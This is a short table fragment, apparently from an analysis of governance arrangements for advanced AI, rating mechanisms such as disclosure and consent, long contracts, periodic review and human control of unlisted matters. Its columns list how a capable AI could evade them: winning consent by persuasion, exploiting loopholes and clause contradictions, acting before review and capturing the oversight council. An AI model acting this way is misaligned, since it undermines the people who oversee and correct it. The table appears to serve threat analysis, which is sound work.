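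| Disclosure and consent | Honest misunderstandings and openly doubtful plans | Plans the AI calls clearly permitted, and consent won by persuasion | Delay | High |
| Very long texts | Loopholes that weaker AI systems can find | Loopholes they can't find, and contradictions between clauses | Negotiation, and reliance on AI readers | High when clauses conflict |
| Expiry, review and amendment | Outdated definitions and slow, unnoticed changes | Anything the AI can exploit before the next review | Worse terms as the AI grows stronger | Moderate |
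| Human control of everything unlisted | Use of gaps that both sides recognise | Claims that the text already settles the matter, and capture of the council | Most of the value of unlisted plans | High |
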